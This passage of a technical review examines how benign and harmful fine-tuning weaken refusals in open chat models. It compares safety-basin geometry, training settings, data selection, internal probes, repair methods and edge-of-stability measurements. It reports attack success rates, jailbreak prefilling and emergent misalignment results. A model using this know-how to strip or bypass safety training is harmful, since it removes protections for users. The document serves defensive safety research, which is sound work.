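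The figure of 251 is the radius that Chen and colleagues give for Qwen2.5-7B, and corresponds to random noise of size 0.003 in every weight. They compare it with the distances that several fine-tuning runs moved the same model:

| Training data | Learning rate | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.14 |
| Alpaca | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |
| AdvBench, harmful | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |

The table supports almost the opposite of the conclusion they draw from these distances, which is that fine-tuning inside the basin doesn't compromise a model's abilities. Qi and colleagues showed that a single pass through Alpaca can weaken refusals, and the longest Alpaca run here covered little more than 1% of the radius. Another table in the paper has refusals unaffected only up to noise of 0.001, which would make the radius about 84, but even that is far larger than the distance any of these runs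 covered. If training at such distances makes a model lose its refusals, the width of the basin in random directions is the wrong measure to use. In the linear model, a run of length 3.14 would leave the basin if it lined up with the slope about 80 times as well as a typical random direction does, even though it would still be nearly perpendicular to the slope.

Plots along actual fine-tuning directions are consistent with this. The basin was narrower and steeper along the Alpaca direction than along random ones. Along the direction of harmful training, refusals collapsed quickly while the other abilities remained. But Chen and colleagues also argue that benign fine-tuning can do no more damage than random noise, since it is meant to improve the model. By "benign" they mean training on data similar to what the model has already seen, which excludes Alpaca and would exclude much of what users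 train on.

For arbitrary directions, they offer a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a model refuses with probability p on average when its weights carry random noise of size σ. After fine-tuning has moved the weights by a distance r, the same average is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, a move of 0.003 leaves a guaranteed refusal rate of 61%, and a move of 0.01 leaves about 2%. All three runs in the table moved much farther than that, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

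### Gentler settings, fewer harmful answers

Developers can test whether gentler training preserves refusals without knowing the exact shape of the basin. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Dolly with a range of learning rates and batch sizes. They also varied gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before changing the weights. When smaller steps slowed learning, they trained for longer. They used MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another model grades from 1 to 10, to check that the models remained useful.

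Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation all reduced the attack success rate at similar MT-Bench scores. With well-chosen settings, Llama-2's rate on AdvBench after training on Dolly fell from 15.96% to 4.62%, and its MT-Bench score rose from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca the rate fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, with a small loss on MT-Bench. (A third harmless dataset, ORCA, did almost no damage in the first place.)

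So a large part of the reported damage came from the training recipe, but better settings did not remove all of it. Peng and colleagues measured a rate of 0.19% for the original Llama-2 chat model on the same 520 requests, so even 4.62% is probably a large increase. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, better settings lowered the rate only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The score on harmless requests from the same collection also fell, from 80.5 to 74.8, which suggests that some of the improvement came from the model answering fewer requests in general.

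At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the attack success rate stayed high regardless of the number of epochs, as Qi and colleagues had found. At a lower learning rate, it fell from 15.56% to 8.56% with more epochs. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model settles in a more stable region. Longer training would normally move the weights farther from their starting point, so if damage simply grew with distance, the attack success rate should have risen.

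They then added an exponential moving average of the weights, which blends each new set of weights with earlier ones:

θ_avg ← m·θ_avg + (1 − m)·θ

Here m sets how much of the earlier average remains. The method needs no safety data, and in most of their tests it worked better than tuning the settings:

| Model and data | Default settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.70% |
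| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | 3.08% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.46% | 13.27% | 3.08% |
| Phi-3-3B, Dolly | 49.04% | 18.27% | 1.54% |

The figures are attack success rates on AdvBench. For Llama-2 fine-tuned on Dolly, averaging slightly reduced usefulness, giving an MT-Bench score of 4.33. A stronger average, with m = 0.4, stopped all attacks from succeeding but lowered the score to 3.29.

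It is not clear why averaging helps so much. The best results came with m = 0.25. Under the printed formula, the starting weights then make up only about a millionth of the average after ten steps, so the average should be almost identical to the latest weights. The paper's text describes the method as blending in the original model's weights during training. A repeated pull towards those weights would explain both the safety and the poorer learning at m = 0.4, but the formula doesn't include one.

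Kim and colleagues interpret their results through the safety basin, and some of their measurements support this. Adding noise of size 0.004 to the weights removed Llama-2's refusals, while its MT-Bench score declined slowly. Runs that changed the weights more tended to have higher attack success rates. In the most relevant test, the team averaged the original and fine-tuned weights equally, and the attack success rate at this halfway point dropped below 3%. If safety were lost gradually, as in a roughly quadratic bowl, about a quarter of the damage would remain there, which for Dolly is about 4%. The result therefore fits a basin slightly better but doesn't rule out a bowl.

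Another of their experiments is evidence against the idea that safety is lost because the weights move too far. They added a penalty on large changes to the weights, which should keep a model inside its basin. On Dolly, the penalty lowered the attack success rate only from 15.96% to 14.42%, and on Alpaca the rate stayed at 18.46%. The penalty was strong enough to hamper learning, since the MT-Bench scores fell by 0.65 and 0.85 points. Limiting the size of each step's gradient helped more, lowering the rate on Dolly to 9.62%.

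### Similar gains, different losses

In the largest recent study of gentle training, *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three new tasks: chemistry questions, the use of software tools, and questions from the American bar exam. They tried seven learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ and three batch sizes, with two epochs per run and three repetitions. To measure forgetting, they tested seven general abilities, such as coding and following instructions, as well as refusal of harmful prompts (WildGuardTest) and resistance to jailbreaks (WildJailbreak).

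Their best-known comparison leaves out the refusal tests. Two runs on tool use differed by only 1.03 percentage points on the new task, but one retained 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities, averaged over six general tests:

| | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Average of six abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | – | – | 41.24 | 64.97 |
| Gentle run | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 |
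| Aggressive run | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 |

The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. A developer who chose between these runs by their score on the new task would pick the aggressive one and lose almost ten points elsewhere for practically no gain. Most of the loss was in coding and following instructions.

A comparison on Llama-3.1-8B measured the average change across five earlier abilities, two of which involved refusals. Training on general-knowledge questions at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ raised the model's score on the new task by 9.3 points but lowered its average on the earlier abilities by 33.0 points. Gentler training, at 1 × 10⁻⁵, raised the new-task score by 12.1 points and did not lower the average.

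For refusals alone, the clearest figures come from the runs with the best combined result on the new task and the nine earlier abilities. Joshi and colleagues selected these runs for each task, and did the same with a 14-billion-weight Qwen model:

| Model and new task | Average of nine abilities, change | WildGuardTest, before and after | WildJailbreak, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, chemistry | −1.4 | 77.2 → 75.1 | 21.5 → 18.0 |
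| 7B, tool use | −2.8 | 77.2 → 73.8 | 21.5 → 17.6 |
| 7B, bar exam | −9.9 | 77.2 → 65.2 | 21.5 → 10.7 |
| 14B, chemistry | −1.3 | 79.8 → 77.9 | 32.8 → 24.9 |
| 14B, tool use | −1.6 | 79.8 → 78.2 | 32.8 → 26.6 |
| 14B, bar exam | −5.3 | 79.8 → 73.5 | 32.8 → 15.2 |

Higher scores mean safer behavior. In all twelve cases, the safety score fell at least as much as the average, and on jailbreaks it often fell much more. A small drop in the average can therefore hide a real loss of safety. After the larger model learned chemistry, for instance, its average fell by only 1.3 points, but its jailbreak score fell by about a quarter.

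The table also gives mixed support to the idea that larger models resist fine-tuning better. The 14-billion-parameter model's score fell less than the 7-billion-parameter model's on plainly harmful prompts but more on jailbreaks, where it had started higher.

Models sometimes learn too little from gentle training. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 23.3 points on the bar exam in its best run, but at most 7.3 when Joshi and colleagues limited the average loss on earlier abilities to 2 points. A third epoch at a low learning rate helped only slightly on chemistry and did not match the gains from higher rates. This trade-off would not exist if every basin contained good solutions to every new task.

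The study's results on batch size differ from those of Kim and colleagues, who found larger batches safer. In the Qwen runs, small batches did no extra harm as long as the learning rate was low, and they often improved learning because they allowed more steps per epoch. In both comparisons above, the run with the larger batch showed more forgetting. The learning rate seems to matter more than the batch size.

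At the highest learning rates, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests in which the model writes its own answer, but by only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice and similar tests. Both refusal tests require written answers. Aggressive training may therefore damage how a model produces answers in general, not just its refusals. This fits the finding that basins appear when researchers grade a model's own answers as pass or fail, but not when they score likelihoods.

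### Distance or direction?

Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning signal of forgetting that needs no tests of earlier abilities. They measured how far the weights drifted, using the sum of all the changes, the straight-line distance, and the largest change in any single weight, each in absolute terms and relative to the size of the weights. Neither these measures nor the loss on the new task noticeably separated the runs that forgot catastrophically from those that did not. This conflicts with a simple version of the basin view, in which runs that forget should have moved farther than runs that don't.

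They report this result in a single sentence and without figures, so they may have missed small differences. It covers forgetting across all nine abilities, while Kim and colleagues' correlation between weight change and attack success covers only refusals. But together with the failure of the distance penalty, it makes distance a poor explanation for forgetting. It also poses a problem for the forgetting formula ½‖Δ‖²κ, because if ‖Δ‖ is about the same in both groups of runs, nearly all the difference in forgetting has to come from κ, the curvature in the direction of the move.

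Supporters of the basin view can reply that a basin need not be round. If two runs move a model's weights the same distance, one can leave the basin while the other stays inside, because the edge is nearer in some directions. The gap between random and worst-case directions makes this plausible. The late drop in safety reported in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* also supports the reply, since it came mainly after substantial drift in "danger directions". The paper describes this pattern as consistent with a safety basin. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) makes a related argument about fine-tuning in general, that once training limits how far a model can drift, the outcome depends mainly on the direction.

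In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the safe direction by subtracting the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its safety-trained version. They called the difference the alignment direction. The model kept refusing when its weights moved far along this direction, but only for short moves along directions obtained from harmful training. The researchers call this shape a "narrow safety basin". Since the harmful directions were almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, AsFT penalizes the part of every update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction.

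In a test with 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, the penalty reduced the share of unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0% without lowering accuracy on the task. With only harmless examples, there was little damage to prevent, and the share fell from 2.4% to 1.6%. The explanation is less convincing than the result. Being perpendicular to the alignment direction can't be what makes a direction dangerous, because random directions are also almost perpendicular to it, and Peng and colleagues had shown that models tolerate long moves along random directions.

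The appeal to direction also makes the basin view harder to test. If the only sign that a run has left the basin is that the model stopped refusing, the view fits every possible outcome. To make predictions, it needs a way to locate the edge before or during training, which the log-odds of refusal might provide. Another test would be to compare two runs with equal drift, only one of which lost its refusals, by measuring the attack success rate at many points on the straight line from the starting weights to each endpoint. If the basin view is right, the rate on one of the lines should stay flat for a long stretch and then rise suddenly, whereas the quadratic formulas predict a steady increase from the start.

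Chen and colleagues came close to this test with two sets of programming examples from research on emergent misalignment. Both sets contained the same requests, but the answers in one had hidden security flaws. They computed a gradient direction from each set and moved Qwen2.5-7B's weights along it. The model kept its general knowledge for about the same distance in both directions, but its refusals failed much sooner along the direction from the flawed code. The model, the requests and the kind of task were the same, so the difference in refusals came from the content of the answers.

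## The view that training data and internal mechanisms decide the outcome

The content of the training data may matter more than the shape of the loss if flawed and secure answers to the same programming requests damage refusals so differently. On this view, refusals weaken when the new examples teach a model to answer in a way that overrides refusing. Learning rate and sharpness would affect the amount of damage but wouldn't be its main cause. The evidence comes from comparing datasets and measuring what happens inside a model before it answers. Nearly all of it concerns refusals, not general forgetting.

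### Harmless datasets that do different damage

Besides testing gentler settings, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ORCA, a set of instructions with detailed explanations written by GPT-4. They drew two samples from it to match the sizes of Dolly and Alpaca:

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Attack success rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 14,400 | 15.96% | 3.88 |
| ORCA, small sample | 15,000 | 0.0% | 4.83 |
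| Alpaca | 49,800 | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| ORCA, large sample | 50,000 | 0.19% | 5.04 |

The test had 520 harmful requests, so 0.19% is one request. At each size, the ORCA model was also slightly or clearly more useful, so its safety was not due to a failure to learn.

It is less certain that the training settings were equal. The paper gives one default recipe for all the datasets, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, but gives the number of epochs only as one to ten, depending on the experiment. The Dolly model has the same attack success rate in this comparison as in others, but its MT-Bench score is 3.88 here and 4.46 in the others, so it is unclear which run the comparison used.

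The scoring may also have favoured ORCA. An answer counted as safe if it contained any phrase from a list that included "As an AI", "illegal" and "Hello!". A model that has learned to write long explanations could mention that something is illegal, explain how to do it, and still be counted as safe. Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the Dolly and Alpaca models, but they reported no GPT-4o score for ORCA.

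Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made a better-controlled comparison in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, always using LoRA, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 200 steps of eight examples. They ran each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds. They counted a model's refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests it complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

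Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, on Dolly in 18, and on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming instructions, in 15. The medical exam questions in MedQA never weakened it, and the school math problems in GSM8K did so only in OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

With the recipe fixed, the choice of data largely, but not entirely, determined whether refusals weakened. The effect of GSM8K depended on the model, as Max Springer and colleagues had also found. Changing only the random seed changed compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

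### Similar prompts, conflicting answers

Kim and colleagues also compared each dataset with a public safety dataset, using a similarity measure called centered kernel alignment. ORCA was the most similar, but its score was only 0.013, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Similarity to safety data might protect refusals, but they doubted that it could explain the result alone.

A direct test found the opposite. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, gave Llama-2-7B its safety training themselves, so they could choose the data. From about 7,700 refusals of harmful requests, they picked those whose internal representations were most or least similar to the data they would use later, or picked at random. They then fine-tuned the resulting models on Alpaca or on the conversation summaries in SamSum. The harmfulness scores afterwards were:

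| New data | Safety examples | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5,000 | 44.67% | 41.33% | 39.67% |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 48.33% | 56.33% | 45.33% |
| SamSum | 5,000 | 39.00% | 36.67% | 35.67% |
| SamSum | 1,000 | 55.00% | 48.67% | 47.67% |

The least similar safety data held up best in all four rows, but beat the most similar by only 3 to 7 points. The amount of safety data mattered more. With all 7,700 examples, the scores were 32.33% after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 29.67% after SamSum.

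A theory by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, may help reconcile the two findings. (This is not the Chen of the basin study.) It covers a developer who mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data and minimizes

task loss + λ × safety loss

where λ sets the weight of safety. The original safety data are often secret, so the developer uses a substitute. The theory guarantees that the remaining loss of safety shrinks as λ grows, apart from an error that depends on how far the substitute differs from the original. Similarity between the old and the substitute safety data therefore helps.

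Overlap between the safety data and the task data has a different effect. Let D(x) be the share of the safety data that consists of prompt x, and let KL(x) measure how much the safety answer to x differs from the task answer. The shortfall on the new task is then at most

λ × the sum of D(x) KL(x), over prompts x in both datasets

If a tenth of the safety prompts also occur in the task data, with KL = 2 for each, and λ = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. The bound is zero if the datasets share no prompts, or if they give the same answers to the prompts they share. Similar data can therefore do harm, but only when the answers conflict. ORCA's careful explanations might agree with safety training more than Alpaca's brief, direct answers do, but nobody has tested this.

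The theory supports the data view less strongly than it first appears to. With λ = 0, which is ordinary fine-tuning without safety examples, the guarantee becomes infinite and therefore uninformative. The theory also assumes that training finds the best possible solution, so the learning rate and the path through the weights cannot affect its result. In a second case, the developer keeps the weights within a distance ε of the start, and safety loss can grow by at most Lε, where L is the steepest slope of the safety loss nearby. Geometry therefore matters when training has to stay local. The experiments measured loss on ORCA as a stand-in for safety data, so they concern general forgetting, not refusals.

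### Finding the harmful examples

Some parts of a harmless dataset damage safety training far more than the whole dataset does. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca's examples by their internal representations and took 100 from a group that asks for lists. In the model trained on all 7,700 safety examples, fine-tuning on these raised the harmfulness score to 69.67%, compared with 64.00% for 100 openly harmful examples and 32.33% for 52,000 examples from Alpaca. The comparison with the 52,000 examples is imperfect because training on datasets of such different sizes can't match both the number of passes and the number of steps. Still, the list requests probably did as much damage as the harmful ones because they taught the model something that refusals depend on, such as how to begin an answer.

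*DataShield* (2026) hypothesizes that fine-tuning on harmless data mainly makes models more compliant in general. Its method ranks training examples by how far they shift a model's internal state from refusing towards complying.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) instead used gradients to find damaging examples. They compared the gradient of each of the 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 with the gradients of unsafe answers and removed the 20% that matched best. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack that adds an optimized string of characters to a harmful request, and their general abilities were mostly unchanged or better. The removed examples included failed uses of software tools and arithmetic word problems, which a filter for harmful content would not remove.

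Reddy and colleagues started from a method that corrects gradients for curvature, but dropped the correction because they only needed a ranking. Plain gradients still produced a useful filter. This suggests that the data has a substantial first-order effect, although it doesn't rule out an effect from curvature.

### Between recognition and refusal

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized it and answered anyway. Guo and colleagues argue for the second explanation. They propose that fine-tuning leaves recognition intact but breaks "routing", their term for the step from recognizing harm to producing a refusal.

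Researchers compared a Llama-3.1-8B model, already trained on about 10,000 extra safety examples, before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. At each layer, they converted the internal state just before the answer into scores for possible first words. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and higher.

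They then copied this state from one model into the other, one layer at a time. Copying later layers had a larger effect. Copying the last layer's state from the safe model restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held over compliance words, and copying in the other direction removed the lead. Guo and colleagues infer that the last layer is the main cause of the change. This inference is weak because after the last layer the model only rescales the state and turns it into word scores, so copying that state should transfer nearly the whole difference, wherever in the network it arose.

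Cao and colleagues tested recognition more directly, with linear probes. A probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal state, with the weights chosen to separate harmful from harmless requests. They fitted probes to each original model and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions, most trained with LoRA and some with full fine-tuning. They read the probes at the end of the request and just before the answer, after the fixed text that marks the start of the model's turn.

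At the end of the request, the old probes still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in every model, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation was a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened and 87% in the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87). The two groups of models began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, which doesn't fit a fault confined to the last layer.

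The near-perfect readings are partly due to an easy test, since the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from new collections, models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer. The contrast remains, but recognition was not fully intact. The study is also correlational, because the probes show what information is present but not whether the model uses it.

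### Erased or displaced?

Bach and colleagues argue most strongly that safety survives fine-tuning. They calculated a model's loss on each of many harmful texts before and after fine-tuning and correlated the two sets of losses. Across three models, each fine-tuned on Dolly both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, the correlations were between 0.85 and 0.99. On harmless datasets they ranged from −0.47 to 0.86. An earlier version of the paper included three more models. Their correlations on harmful texts were 0.99 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, 0.77 for Mistral and 0.80 for Gemma 2.

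They also varied the weights of a Llama-3 model over a small grid in two directions and compared the curvature of the loss across the grid before and after fine-tuning. The pattern changed by 1.46% for harmful texts and 20.37% for Alpaca, and by 12.79% and 71.98% in a LoRA run. They conclude from these results that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the weight space without erasing it.

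The measurements aren't enough to show that the mechanism behind refusals is intact, because a correlation isn't affected by a change that shifts the losses on all the texts equally. If the losses on three harmful texts fall from 8, 9 and 10 to 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is exactly 1, although the model now assigns all three a much higher probability. In the study, LoRA raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 1.4% to 25.5%, yet the correlation was 0.995, so this measure hardly responds to such a loss of refusals.

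Their repair method provides better evidence. It raises the loss on 50 harmful examples while trying to leave the fine-tuned task alone, by changing the weights in the direction

H⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the loss on the harmful examples and H is the Hessian of the task loss, which they approximate. Suppose g has a slope of 1 in each of two directions, and the task loss has a curvature of 100 in one and 1 in the other. The method then moves 0.01 in the first direction and 1 in the second, so most of the change happens where the task can tolerate it. The shares of harmful requests answered were:

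| Model and fine-tuning | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, full | 0.0% | 52.0% | 22.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 1.4% | 42.0% | 10.5% |

The repair restored nearly all the refusals after LoRA fine-tuning, with a small drop in task performance, but much of the damage remained after full fine-tuning. The repaired refusals were also easier to bypass than the original model's. When Bach and colleagues forced Llama-3.1 to begin its answer with four tokens of compliance, the repaired LoRA version gave harmful answers in 63.0% of cases, compared with 47.4% for the original model and 78.4% for the unrepaired LoRA version.

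Guo and colleagues restored refusals with ordinary training. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. When Hsiung and colleagues mixed 1,000 safety examples into the first instruction training of a base model, its harmfulness score was still about 21%. The training mixtures differ too much for an exact comparison, but relearning seems faster than learning, as one would expect if some of the original safety training had survived. However, a model could also reach a 0% attack success rate by refusing too many requests, and the general tests that Guo and colleagues ran afterwards would not detect this.

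Their other demonstration is less convincing. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" lowered the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in one fine-tuned model and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another, without further training. But most language models would tend to continue those words with a refusal, whether or not they had detected any harm.

"Displaced" thus describes recognition fairly well, but safety training may not have added recognition. Cao and colleagues point out that base models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety training mainly teaches a model to act on that distinction, and this is the part that weakens, though only partially. When Cao and colleagues fitted new probes to the models with weakened refusals, the probes recovered 67% of the original separation just before the answer. Some of the information had moved to where the old probes could not detect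 it, and some was no longer linearly available at that point.

Harmful data may do deeper damage. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ten harmful examples weakened activity along the internal directions associated with refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and also shifted the directions themselves.

### Data acting through gradients and curvature

Defenders of the geometric views can accept most of these findings. Data change a model only through gradients, and each dataset has its own loss, with different slopes and curvature. Cao and colleagues used the same learning rate for Alpaca and MedQA, but that rate may have been close to the sharpness limit for one and far below it for the other. Max Springer and colleagues' overlap score also separated most dangerous datasets from harmless ones after full fine-tuning.

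An account of internal mechanisms is also compatible with a geometric explanation, since it describes what changed in the model, not why training changed it. Guo and colleagues attribute the broken routing to new sharpness in the last layers. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1 answered 24.5% of harmful requests after plain gradient steps, compared with 3.0% after steps of comparable size with the curvature correction. The plain steps also did far more harm to its reasoning. Correcting for curvature therefore helps to restore refusals, although this doesn't show that curvature caused their loss.

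The reply supports a role for geometry in a broad sense better than it supports a role for sharpness. If the gradient of the new data already points towards fewer refusals, the damage can occur without curvature. Sharpness matters only if it explains differences in damage that remain after accounting for the direction and size of the weight change.

A researcher could test this view by changing only the answers in the training data. Alpaca exists in two versions with the same prompts, one with answers from an older OpenAI model and one with answers from GPT-4. The researcher could train the same model on each version with identical settings, then compare the results at equal distances from the starting weights. If refusals differed while the curvature of a refusal loss was about the same along both paths, the content of the answers would be affecting refusals through the slope of that loss.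 A much higher curvature along the more damaging path would favour the geometric views.

Lowering the learning rate would test the narrower claim that catapults or instability at the edge of stability explain why Alpaca does much more damage than ORCA. Both effects disappear when the steps are small enough, so neither could explain the gap if it remained large at very low rates, after equal progress on each task. The steering theory could, because it applies to infinitely small steps, but it predicts that the damage starts slowly.

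The timing observed so far fits that prediction poorly. In the runs of Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, the separation just before the answer had fallen to half its original size after 25 of the 200 steps, and it ended at 45%. At step 25, compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. However, the weights can change a lot in 25 steps at LoRA's high learning rates, so a decisive test would measure the separation after each of the first few steps and the slope of the refusal loss along each update.

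## Does fine-tuning reach the edge of stability?

The edge of stability and the catapult both require an unstable run, so neither can erase refusals if fine-tuning stays below the stability limit throughout. Curvature could still matter, because the forgetting formula and the steering theory also apply to stable training.

No published study appears to have checked whether a safety-trained model reaches the edge of stability during fine-tuning. The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers, pre-training and the starting points of LoRA runs. Unless noted otherwise, the studies below measured loss, curvature or accuracy on a task, not refusals or general forgetting.

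### Why small batches need another measure

Small batches keep sharpness below 2/η, but Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) argue in *Edge of Stochastic Stability* that this does not show that such runs are stable. Each step follows the loss on one batch, and the curvature of that loss can be far from the average.

Training on one example at a time can diverge even when the average curvature is below the stability limit for full-batch training. Suppose a model has one weight x and two training examples, whose losses have curvatures of 290 and 10 and are both minimized at x = 0. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, the limit is 2/η = 200, and the average curvature is 150. Full-batch training multiplies x by −0.5 at each step and converges. Training on one example at a time multiplies x by −1.9 or 0.9, depending on the example, so ten steps, five on each example, make |x| about 15 times as large.

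Andreyev and Beneventano therefore define batch sharpness, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient:

batch sharpness = average of g_BᵀH_B g_B / average of ‖g_B‖²

Here g_B and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on batch B. In the example, batch sharpness is about 290, which correctly indicates instability. In image classifiers trained with plain SGD, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed near it for every batch size tested, while ordinary sharpness settled lower. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* offers a theoretical explanation for that gap. Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, found another limit at small batch sizes, which depends on the trace of the neural tangent kernel rather than the largest Hessian eigenvalues.

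A run at the edge can't be identified from a jagged loss curve either, because differences between batches keep the weights moving even where the loss is flat. To tell this noise from instability, one can raise the learning rate mid-run, which makes a merely noisy run noisier but causes a run at the edge to catapult. In an earlier version of their paper, Andreyev and Beneventano did this to a classifier whose ordinary sharpness was below 2/η for both the old and the new learning rate, and the loss still spiked. When they lowered the learning rate instead, another phase of progressive sharpening began.

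With momentum, the limit also depends on batch size. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, trained image classifiers using SGD with momentum β. Batch sharpness settled near 2(1 + β)/η with large batches and near 2(1 − β)/η with small ones. Their SGD sums past gradients, whereas Adam averages them, and averaging in effect multiplies the learning rate by 1 − β. With β = 0.9, this conversion makes the large-batch level 38/η, the familiar limit for Adam, and the small-batch level 2/η. They did not test Adam, but if the result carries over, momentum does not raise the limit for small-batch fine-tuning above 2/η, its value without momentum.

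### A test for language models

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, devised a test that works for AdamW and for any batch size. They take a checkpoint and replace the loss on each batch with its quadratic approximation at that point. They freeze the numbers by which Adam divides each gradient, but let the momentum evolve. Then they simulate 25 or 50 training steps on this simplified loss at a range of learning rates, using the same batches each time. At low rates the weights stay near the checkpoint, and above some rate η* they run away. The ratio

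q = η*/η

compares this critical rate with the one the run actually used. Training counts as being at the edge when q is between 0.9 and 1.1. A value of 1.4 means that the rate could rise by about 40% before the simulation became unstable. For full-batch gradient descent, η* is 2 divided by the sharpness, so the test agrees with the original definition.

The simulation would fail without a correction for negative curvature. If the loss has a curvature of −5 in some direction, each step of gradient descent at η = 0.01 multiplies a displacement in that direction by 1.05, so it grows about 130-fold in 100 steps. Cutting η to 0.001 only slows this growth. The quadratic approximation therefore diverges at every learning rate, although real training doesn't.

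Cai and colleagues call this situation the edge of convexity. By their definition, the Hessian must have a negative eigenvalue that is small compared with the largest positive one, in practice at most a tenth of its size. To separate it from the edge of stability, they add a penalty that raises every eigenvalue by the size of the most negative one. In simulations at one checkpoint, the transition between stable and unstable learning rates was sharp only with the penalty.

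The edge of convexity makes it risky to extrapolate quadratic formulas, because a quadratic with negative curvature predicts that the loss falls without limit in some directions. It does not cause forgetting. The extrapolation problem shrinks towards the end of pre-training. As the learning rate decayed in the smallest model, the most negative eigenvalue went from about −850 to between −56 and −540, and its magnitude fell from about 9% of the largest positive eigenvalue to 3% or less.

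### Where the edge appears and disappears

Cai and colleagues applied the test to over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 pre-training runs, in models with 43 to 787 million weights. An earlier abstract by Cai and colleagues reports the same pattern for models with up to 1.7 billion. (*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* found progressive sharpening at 7 billion.)

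In the three larger models, runs with the three lowest peak learning rates, 0.0003 to 0.00125, had 54 of 90 checkpoints at the edge of stability. At peak rates of 0.01 and above, only 12 of 90 were at the edge, mostly because training had gone past it. With a peak of 0.04, the critical rate averaged about a tenth of the rate in use. Those models kept training but ended with a higher loss, so a run can go far beyond the limit of its quadratic approximation without collapsing.

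The results that matter most for fine-tuning concern sudden drops in the learning rate. Before the drop, at least 85% of the tested checkpoints in every run were at the edge. Afterwards the picture depended on the rates:

| Learning rate before | Learning rate after | Checkpoints at the edge after the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.0056 | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 0.0028 | 7 of 36 |
| 0.002 | 0.0012 | None |
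| 0.002 | 0.0009 | None |
| 0.002 | 0.0006 | None |
| 0.0005 | 0.00035 | None |

A low learning rate alone doesn't keep a model off the edge of stability, since the run at 0.0005 had reached it before the drop. Staying off the edge seems to depend on how far the rate falls and how much the model still sharpens afterwards. A typical rate for full fine-tuning, 2 × 10⁻⁵, is about a sixteenth of the lowest peak rate in these experiments. If a 30% cut can take a model off the edge for the rest of its run, a much larger cut followed by a few hundred steps of fine-tuning should usually leave it well below the edge.

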